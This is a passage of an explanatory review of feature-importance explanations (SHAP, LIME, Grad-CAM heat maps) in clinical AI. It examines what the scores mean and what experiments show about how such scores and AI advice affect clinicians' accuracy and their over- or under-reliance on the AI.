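# Feature-importance explanations in clinical AI: their effect on clinicians' judgement and their use in correcting the model

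## What an importance score is, and how a judgement made with it is measured

Many clinical AI systems estimate something about a patient, such as the risk of death or the right dose of a drug, and show how much each piece of the patient's data contributed to the estimate. The contributions may appear as a list of numbers, coloured bars or, for an X-ray, patches of colour over the image. Researchers call this a feature-importance explanation, or feature attribution. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020), a survey of the field, puts most methods for explaining a trained model in this class.

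In an invented case, an emergency doctor is treating a 78-year-old man with a fever and low blood pressure. The hospital's model puts his risk of dying within thirty days at 45% and recommends intensive care. Two importance scores appear below the recommendation, +0.25 for lactate and +0.10 for age. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen. The doctor had planned to keep him on an ordinary ward. She can follow the recommendation or overrule it, and she may also look at the scores and think the model has made a mistake, such as giving his age too little weight.

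Does the clinician decide better when she sees the scores than when she sees only the recommendation? If she is right that a score is off, can anyone use her objection to correct the model? The answers depend on what the +0.25 means and what "decide better" means, and both are less obvious than they look in the display.

### From a prediction to a score

The two numbers beside the man's risk are local scores, which concern one prediction for one patient. A global score describes the model's average behaviour and is commonly calculated by averaging the size of the local scores, ignoring plus and minus, over many patients. According to interview research cited in *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), clinicians want both kinds. Local scores are relevant to the patient being treated, while global scores help to check the model against medical knowledge before anyone uses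 it. For example, developers should worry if a sepsis model relies heavily on inputs unrelated to sepsis.

But a global average gives each feature a single score, which can hide differences in how the feature affects predictions for different patients. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) computed scores for a model of falls in a cohort of 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. Age lowered the predicted risk for patients under about 65 and raised it for older ones. Among low-risk patients, the score for a past stroke tended to have opposite signs on either side of that age, as did the score for antipsychotic drugs.

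The scores in the invented case come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the patient's data and the payout is the prediction. The score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

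*N* is the set of all *M* inputs, *S* runs over every group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The difference in the large brackets is how much the output changes when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*, so the sum is the average change from revealing *i*, taken over all those possible orders.

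Suppose a model has two inputs, lactate and age. Its estimate is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.15 with age alone and 0.45 with both. Adding lactate first raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30, or by 0.20. Adding it after age raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.45, or by 0.30. Each order has a weight of one half, so lactate scores 0.25. Age adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, so it scores 0.10. The two scores add up to 0.35, which is the difference between the estimate with both inputs and the estimate with neither.

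The display also leaves out the interaction between lactate and age. On their own, lactate would have added 0.20 and age 0.05. The other 0.10 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A model with no such interaction, in which lactate always added 0.25 and age always added 0.10, would produce the same two bars for this patient. The doctor who thinks that age counted for too little cannot tell from the bars which of these two models she is using.

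Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores and the starting value sum to the model's output; a missing input scores zero; and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. This result holds for a given *v*, and most of the difficulty is in choosing *v*.

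Few models can run with an input left blank, so the software has to substitute a value for lactate when it computes the output "without lactate". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes the usual options. The software can draw lactate values from other patients regardless of this patient's other characteristics, draw them only from patients who match this one on the known inputs, or insert a single fixed reference value. The first two options give the same scores only if the inputs are statistically independent, and lactate and blood pressure are not independent in sick people. The usual shortcuts for computing SHAP still assume independence, so the software may run the model on combinations of values that no living patient has.

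The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent inputs, a SHAP score is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose that lactate has a weight of 0.10 per unit and the patient's value is 3. With the same model and the same blood test, the score is +0.15 against a ward average of 1.5 and −0.10 against an intensive-care average of 4. A doctor can hardly judge whether a score has the right sign unless she knows which patients the comparison is with.

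Calculating the exact average can take too much computation, because two inputs make four combinations but thirty make more than a billion. For most models, programs therefore estimate the average from a sample of combinations.

### LIME and heat maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model's behaviour around a single case with a simple linear formula, whose coefficients are the importance scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), make many altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off, and run the model on every copy. They then fit the formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In their opening example, a model predicts flu, and the display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against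 it. Unlike SHAP scores, LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's standard weights for the copies can violate that property or the consistency property, and that a particular set of weights makes the same regression produce Shapley values. LIME also generates the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

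Heat maps are the common way to display importance scores for images, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely known method for making them. The method, also called Grad-CAM, applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image one kind of pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score for a diagnosis would respond to a small change in each grid and averages that response over the grid to get one weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero, and overlays the result on the image as colour. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids were 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest film 35 centimetres wide one cell would be 2.5 centimetres across.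 The colours do not add up to the prediction, and the map omits evidence against the diagnosis. It also shows which places mattered but not why, a limit that Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge. A bright patch over the lower left lung is equally consistent with a model that reacts to pneumonia there and one that reacts to a tube lying across the same spot.

These scores describe how the model computes its output, not what causes the patient's outcome. Lactate's +0.25 means that the output is 0.25 higher, averaged over orders, with this lactate value than with a stand-in. It does not follow that lowering the man's lactate would lower his risk of death by 25 points, or at all. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely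 state and which rarely hold. Markus and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. A pattern like that can arise when hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. A score of −0.05 for asthma would then describe the model correctly, but it would be dangerous to use it to guide treatment.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

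The asthma score shows the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it agrees with what the reader already believes, which for a clinician means medical knowledge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, drew this distinction and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

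The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one matters in medicine because a model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. If the model relies on the mark, a faithful heat map highlights it and a radiologist can object, but a plausible, unfaithful map highlights the lung and gives her no reason to. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence about the model. When an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model, the method that computed the score, or the clinician's expectation.

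Developers can test faithfulness to some extent. Bakumenko and colleagues describe deletion tests, in which developers remove the inputs with the highest scores and check that the prediction changes substantially, and sanity checks, in which they alter the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes too. They add a stability test, which checks that two nearly identical patients get similar scores. But no one has a set of known correct scores to compare an explanation against. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking of inputs and 0 means no relation. They argue that the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each measures something slightly different about the model. If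 that is right, a hospital that shows importance scores ought to state what they measure, since a number such as "+0.25" doesn't make that clear on its own.

### Counting right decisions

Even if the scores are as good as such scores get, they may not help the doctor. Whether they do depends surprisingly heavily on how one measures help.

Much research on people and AI has asked participants how much they trust the system. Trust in this sense is the confidence clinicians say they have in the AI, while reliance is what they do with its advice. The two can easily differ. A doctor may doubt a system but follow it because she has no better source, or rate it highly because it tends to agree with her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance from several fields and concluded that stated trust does not show whether people follow advice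 when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. To measure either, an experimenter has to know which cases the AI got right and report them separately from those it got wrong. A single accuracy figure is not enough, as the following example shows. A clinician makes a yes-or-no decision on each of 100 cases, of which the AI gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Working alone, she is right on 70% of the cases in each group. She then gets the AI's advice, and after that the advice with an explanation whose only effect is to make her agree with the AI more often.

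| | Clinician alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 AI-right cases | 56 | 72 | 76 |
| Right on the 20 AI-wrong cases | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Right on all 100 cases | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Same decision as the AI | 62 | 86 | 92 |

Overall accuracy rises at each step, from 70 to 78 to 80. In a paper that reported only this row, the explanation would appear to help. But the clinician catches fewer of the AI's errors at each step. If she had signed every recommendation without reading it, she would also have been right on 80 cases, but would have caught none of the errors.

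The gain from the explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which researchers often choose when they design an experiment. If the clinician behaves exactly as in the last two columns (right on 90% and then 95% of AI-right cases, and on 30% and then 20% of AI-wrong ones) but the AI is right on only 60 of the 100 cases, her total is 66 with advice alone and 65 with the explanation. In this example, the explanation improves her total only when the AI is right more than two times in three. Experimenters who include extra AI errors so that they have enough to analyse will therefore tend to find explanations of this kind harmful, while those who use a realistic error rate will tend to find them useful. Neither total carries over to a hospital where the AI has a different error rate. The separate rows for AI-right and AI-wrong cases carry over better, provided that clinicians behave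 in the hospital as they did in the experiment.

Even these rows mix up two things. If the doctor and the AI both thought of intensive care from the start, her correct decision owes nothing to the advice, yet it counts as a success of reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, that looks only at cases where clinician and AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. It yields two rates:

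- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI right, the share in which she adopted the AI's answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which she kept her own.

Both rates should be as near 100% as possible: the share of her wrong answers that a clinician corrects when the AI is right, and the share of her right answers that she keeps when it is wrong. We can calculate them for the worked example if we assume that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Alone, she was wrong on 24 of the 80 cases the AI got right. She corrects 16 of those (67%) with the AI's advice and 20 (83%) when the explanation is added. Alone, she was right on 14 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong. She keeps 6 of those answers (43%) with the advice and 4 (29%) when the explanation is added. The explanation raises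 the first rate and lowers the second, which is characteristic of an explanation that persuades without informing. One that helped her tell good advice from bad would raise at least one rate without lowering either.

The scheme requires the clinician to commit to an answer before she sees the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way in at least part of their design. In many clinical systems, though, the recommendation is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record. Writing down a first answer may make it harder to give up, so rates from these experiments may differ from behaviour on the ward for this reason alone.

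### The two rates among 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values for both rates, from an experiment with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. It was a vignette study, meaning that the physicians decided on written cases instead of patients in their care. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided. They then saw a language model's answer and the passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or revised their own answer. The explanations were citations, not importance scores, but judgements made with importance scores need to be measured in the same way.

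Physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time (110 of 171 decisions). When the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (31 of 48). Neither rate includes the remaining 517 decisions, in which the physician and the model were initially both right or both wrong.

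The published counts can also be split into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, and the result looks a lot like the invented table. On the 644 decisions in which the model was right, physicians went from 73% correct to 90%. On the 92 in which it was wrong, they went from 52% correct to 34%. The average gain of nearly 12 points therefore includes an 18-point loss on the model's errors, which a physician's review is supposed to catch.

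Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged that at least one citation supported the model's answer. Perceived support was associated with better decisions when the model was right and worse ones when it was wrong. Physicians adopted correct advice in 76.9% of the relevant cases when they saw support, compared with 34.0% when they did not. They resisted wrong advice in 8 of 23 cases when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 when they did not.

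The resistance figures are based on 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 64.6% figure runs from 51.0% to 78.4%. No group saw the model's answer without citations, so the experiment cannot show that the citations had any effect. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more favourably. No group reconsidered the questions without the AI, so some of the corrected answers may have come from thinking again.

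Under-reliance is also a problem. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In such a setting, an explanation that only increased agreement with the AI might help, at least while the AI was right much more often than its users.

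Experiments that vary the explanation tend to measure two rates, how often people adopt correct advice and how often they keep their own correct answers, and to find that one rises as the other falls or that both change little. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists feature-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, based on two studies. Of the review's 22 experiments, 20 tested novices. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature-based explanations with explanations that showed similar examples. Participants who saw examples adopted correct advice more often than those who saw only feature-based explanations, by between 0.3% and 32.9%. But they kept their own correct answers less often than participants with no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. These intervals are so wide that the directions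 of the effects are more informative than their sizes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language and found that they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall gain must therefore have come from the trials in which the AI was right, and the paper cautions against reading it as a sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

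## Importance scores from patient records and treatment decisions

The dermatology physicians saw citations, and most participants in the other experiments on reliance were novices. Only a few experiments have shown importance scores to clinicians who were choosing a drug, setting a dose or estimating a risk from a patient's record. To learn what the scores add, researchers have to compare advice shown with scores to the same advice shown without them. Several of the studies with encouraging results did not make this comparison.

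### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians in the United States to choose antidepressants for invented patients (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*). Nearly nine in ten of the clinicians were psychiatrists, and each clinician worked through 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no AI advice and served as the baseline. The other twelve came with a recommended drug, which was right in eight and wrong in four.

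Five experienced psychopharmacologists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's score for a scenario was the experts' most common rating of the drug they chose. The right recommendations were drugs rated 1, and the wrong ones were drugs rated 0. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, without using AI, so that they could control the errors. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of one model's accuracy.

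The recommendations appeared in four forms. The first had no explanation. The second had a placebo explanation, which stated that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. A placebo looks like a reason but gives no information about the case, so it helps researchers separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. The third had a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The fourth gave prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

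On average, clinicians scored 0.357 alone and 0.356 with advice. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 by itself, so a clinician who accepted every recommendation would have done almost twice as well. Clinicians' scores rose to 0.384 when the advice was right and fell to 0.299 when it was wrong, though only the fall was statistically significant. The average barely changed because there were two right recommendations for every wrong one, so the gain and the loss cancelled out.

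| Average score (0.357 with no AI) | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians had the lowest score in the table, 0.262, when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation. They scored 0.298 when they received wrong advice without an explanation, so the estimated effect of the explanation is a drop of only 0.036. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the published intervals imply an effect between a drop of about 0.10 and a rise of about 0.03, so it is unclear whether the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. Jacobs and colleagues say that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but the significant difference they report is between 0.262 and the 0.357 that clinicians scored with no AI, which includes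 the harm from the wrong advice itself.

Wrong advice led clinicians to worse choices, and listing the features behind the advice did not restore their scores to the baseline. Their scores were significantly below the baseline when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, but not when it came without one. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two, because the score without an explanation was also well below the baseline (0.298 against 0.357). Each clinician saw wrong advice with a feature-based explanation only once, so the experiment could reliably detect an added harm of about 0.10 but would probably have missed a smaller one.

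The clinicians also followed little of the advice, which limits how much any explanation could have changed their choices. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The screen listed four other reasonable drugs below the main recommendation, so a clinician could reject the top one and still choose from the AI's list. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days in August 2019 and paid them with a gift card. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect hurried answers, although the experts' ratings were also a demanding standard, since competent psychiatrists often differ on this decision.

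### Doses and survival estimates

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a decision with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors how much fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, they would give a patient with sepsis over the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor set doses for twelve patients from a pool of 24, under four conditions:

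- the patient's data alone;
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data and the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis;
- the data, the suggested doses and the five features that ranked as most important.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much their doses differed from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data.

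| Average change in dose from data alone | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with importance scores | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion changed both doses significantly, with or without the scores, but information about other doctors' doses did not. Adding the scores made almost no difference, as the fluid figures with and without them differed by 5 ml, with standard deviations of 60 and 83 ml. Doctors took about the same time per case in all four conditions, between 79 and 83 seconds, which suggests that they did not study the scores for long. How useful they said the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice.

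Nagendran and colleagues counted a change in either direction as positive, so the table shows that the doses changed but not whether they moved towards the AI's suggestion. Doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the recommendation was higher than the usual dose and less varied when it was lower. The researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number, so the p-values for the AI's effect (between 0.002 and 0.010) are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Because nobody knows the right dose, the experiment measures the AI's influence but not whether the patients would have been better off.

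The scores were also unusual. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. Its explanation ranked a patient's features by how close each was to the group's average. If heart rate topped the list, the doctor could tell that it was typical of the group, but not whether it had raised or lowered the suggested dose. A SHAP score would at least have shown the direction and size of each feature's contribution. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. To explain the lack of effect, Nagendran and colleagues also propose that the suggested dose alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or that doctors making one demanding decision after another may have quickly fallen into a habit of using or ignoring the list.

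An experiment in Vienna came close to testing whether the mere appearance of importance scores makes advice more persuasive. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 anaesthetists and intensive-care physicians the records of 59 critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival, saw an AI system's estimate and then gave a final estimate. They believed they were working with two AI systems, one of which explained its estimates, but both displayed the same predetermined estimate for each patient. The explanation was a placebo, a graphic of supposedly influential factors, some real and some fictional, with randomly generated values.

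Laxar and colleagues measured influence as weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the AI's that the physician moved:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{AI's estimate}}$$

A physician who starts at 60%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 54% has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with the graphic and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the AI's.

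A display that only looked like importance scores did not make physicians follow the advice more, even though they later recalled trusting the "explaining" system more. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that physicians do not defer to just any chart, but the experiment did not test genuine scores. Some physicians questioned the factors in the graphic, with good reason, and their doubts may have cancelled out any persuasive effect of an explanation. Laxar and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect a large effect, a difference in weight of 0.2, so it could have missed a smaller one.

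### Studies with better results

The most striking improvement comes from *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each judged whether eight patients had strep throat, a bacterial infection, from their age, sex, symptoms and a photograph of the throat. For the first four patients, they had the Modified Centor Score, an established clinical rule that adds up points for age, fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. For the last four, they had a mock-up AI's prediction. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy figures, another saw similar cases, and a third group of 39 saw bars showing how much each of four findings, such as pus and enlarged tonsils, contributed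 to the prediction.

Clinicians who saw the bars detected 60% of the strep infections, compared with 10% for all participants when they used the clinical rule. The other two groups detected 62%. These gains are large, but the AI in this experiment was never wrong, so better judgement would look the same as more agreement with it. The group with the bars was also right about 65% of the patients without strep. Each set of four patients included two with strep, so this group was right about 62.5% of patients overall. Gomez and colleagues separately report that the group agreed with the AI 63% of the time, which is the same figure after rounding.

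The comparison with the clinical rule was also uneven. For patients who had strep, the rule displayed a likelihood of between 11% and 17%, while the AI displayed the word "positive". A clinician who read the rule's figure and answered "negative" reasoned sensibly, but Gomez and colleagues scored that answer as a missed infection. Everyone used the rule first and the AI second, on different patients, so practice and case difficulty may also have affected the result.

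No group saw the AI's prediction alone. The closest was the group that saw it with only general accuracy figures. That group agreed with the AI, and so was right, 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the group that saw the feature-contribution bars and 76% for the group that saw similar cases. The bars therefore came last, although only their gap from the similar cases was significant. Clinicians who saw the bars also wanted a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients who did not have strep, compared with 30% under the clinical rule, which is a real drawback for a service meant to spare people a trip to the clinic.

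In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that several Chinese hospitals use for dialysis patients and for women expecting twins or more. AICare plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists the importance of each feature, and users can click a feature to see its history. It also provides a summary written by a language model and compares the patient with others. Sixteen clinicians, from medical students and nurses to chief physicians, each judged ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same record. They estimated the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of premature birth for the pregnant women.

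The clinicians reported a lower mental workload with AICare, 41.6 on a 100-point scale compared with 47.5 without it. Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy only for the eight participants at one hospital's nephrology department, where it rose from 62.5% without AICare to 72.5% with it. Each participant judged five cases in each condition, so this was a rise from 25 to 29 correct judgements out of 40, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619). The model alone was right on 80% of the ten cases used there.

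The result also differed by experience. The five senior clinicians went from 14 correct judgements out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. In screen recordings of twelve participants, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors did and paged through the list of features about twice as often, which may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues think that the seniors used the display to test the model's reasoning, while the juniors used it to structure their own. This is plausible and would matter a great deal for training, but three juniors are too few to establish it. The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists five deaths among the ten cases from this hospital, but the sensitivity and specificity it gives for the model on those cases are only possible if there were three.

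Even a clear gain could not have been attributed to the importance scores, because clinicians had either all of AICare or none of it. The risk curve or the prediction alone could have helped them. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but their accuracy figures combine these with the cases it got right.

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, report a larger gain among physicians assessing lung cancer patients. Their model uses clinical and blood data to predict how patients with advanced disease will fare on immunotherapy. Twenty physicians made 200 assessments, first unaided and then with the model's prediction and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, while specificity, the same share for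 negative cases, fell slightly. Part of the change may therefore come from physicians predicting positive outcomes more readily.

The physicians never saw the prediction without the SHAP scores, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. It may also be smaller at other hospitals, because 80 of the 100 patients in this part of the study came from hospitals whose records had helped to train the model. On patients from a hospital outside the training data, the model's AUC for predicting whether treatment would control the disease fell from 0.71 to 0.55 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

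More accurate predictions do not necessarily change clinicians' decisions about care. In a randomised vignette study, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that clinicians judged prognosis more accurately when they saw a machine-learning estimate of mortality risk. The clinicians' decisions about palliative care referral and end-of-life planning did not change. The estimates came without explanations, which Parikh and colleagues propose adding in future experiments. The physicians in the lung cancer study predicted outcomes but did not choose treatments, so any improvement in their predictions might not have changed their treatment decisions.

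### What the comparisons can support

| Experiment | Same advice without scores? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes | Drug choices against expert ratings, with right and wrong advice separated |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Yes | Change in dose |
| Laxar and colleagues | Yes, but the scores were random | Movement towards the AI's estimate |
| Gomez and colleagues | No | Correct diagnoses, with right advice only |
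| Zhu and colleagues | No | Correct risk estimates, all cases together |
| Prelaj and colleagues | No | Correct predictions before and after seeing the AI |

In all the experiments with favourable results, clinicians received the prediction and the explanation together. These results are evidence, of varying strength, that clinicians can do better with an AI system than without one. That matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system, but the experiments give it no reason to prefer a version with importance scores to one without them.

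Where researchers did make the comparison, the scores had little effect, on average, on how far clinicians followed the advice. But the average could stay the same even if the scores led doctors to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Nagendran and colleagues could not have detected this, because they had no correct dose to compare with.

Jacobs and colleagues found no sign that feature-based explanations helped clinicians recognise wrong advice, though their experiment could have shown it. With an explanation, clinicians scored almost the same as without one when the advice was right (0.397 compared with 0.394). They scored somewhat lower when it was wrong (0.262 compared with 0.298), where an explanation that helped them recognise errors should have raised the score. The experiment is too small to exclude a modest benefit. Its explanations also did not come from a real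 model, so they could not have exposed a real model's mistake, such as a shortcut.

Two newer studies used real models but were even smaller. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) has the right comparison, between no AI, advice without explanations and advice with explanations, but included only eight clinicians and 40 patient records. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* (2025) compared a human expert, the AI alone and a rater who saw the AI's predictions with visual explanations. It used ten brain-tumour cases, so one changed answer would shift accuracy by ten percentage points.

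A rough calculation suggests that a decisive experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose clinicians who see plain advice are right on 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and importance scores raise this to 35%. Researchers would need about 1,400 decisions on such cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if every decision were independent of the others. If the AI is wrong one time in five, that means about 7,000 decisions per condition in total. Jacobs and colleagues, who made their simulated AI wrong one time in three, had at most 220 decisions on wrong advice for each type of explanation.

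## Heat maps on medical images and diagnostic accuracy

Importance scores could be more useful on images than in a list of blood tests, where a doctor who sees "+0.25" beside a lactate value has nothing to check the number against. When a heat map marks a patch of an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the lung underneath. She may notice something she had missed, or find nothing there and start to doubt the AI's answer.

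A heat map shows which region influenced the output, but the reader has to work out what the model detected there. The location may be most of what she needs when the difficulty is in finding something small, such as a thin layer of blood on a brain scan. It adds very little when she can already see the finding and has to decide what it is, as with a dark mole in the middle of a photograph.

Heat maps from real models can also be less informative about location than they look. Researchers in Hyderabad compared the heat maps of four AI models with the regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report on this audit, the maps located the abnormality in typical cases no better than a simple template of where it usually occurs. Fluid around the lung, for example, tends to collect at the bottom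 of the chest, so a map that always highlighted that area would look right for most patients even if it did not depend on the image. The maps from two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did follow the individual image in unusual cases, where the abnormality was far from its average position. Radiologists who judged maps for 124 cases also disagreed with the automatic measure about which maps were plausible, and a broad highlighted area could convince them more than a precise one.

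### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

A randomised experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024 tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians in the United States. The group included 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of the 220 were still in residency. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. For each one, they opened the image, then saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI system, which they could accept, edit or reject. The diagnosis was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

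Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's. The researchers called this a global explanation because it describes how the system works in general. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand to imitate a good AI system, so the boxes were probably more accurate than many automatic heat maps.

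| | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, AI right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnosis, AI wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Seconds spent on the advice, AI right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on the advice, AI wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the AI was right, physicians with boxes did better by 7.5 percentage points, a difference well beyond chance. When it was wrong, they did 2.5 points worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment had far fewer of these cases.

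The results for individual X-rays fit the idea that a box mainly helps people find things. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. For a hernia of the stomach into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For a collapsed right lung, it was 97% in both groups. But a box can mark only what the AI has reported, so it can't direct a reader to something the AI has missed. When the AI wrongly called the hernia X-ray normal, only 5 of 23 physicians in the box group and 5 of 25 in the other group made the correct diagnosis.

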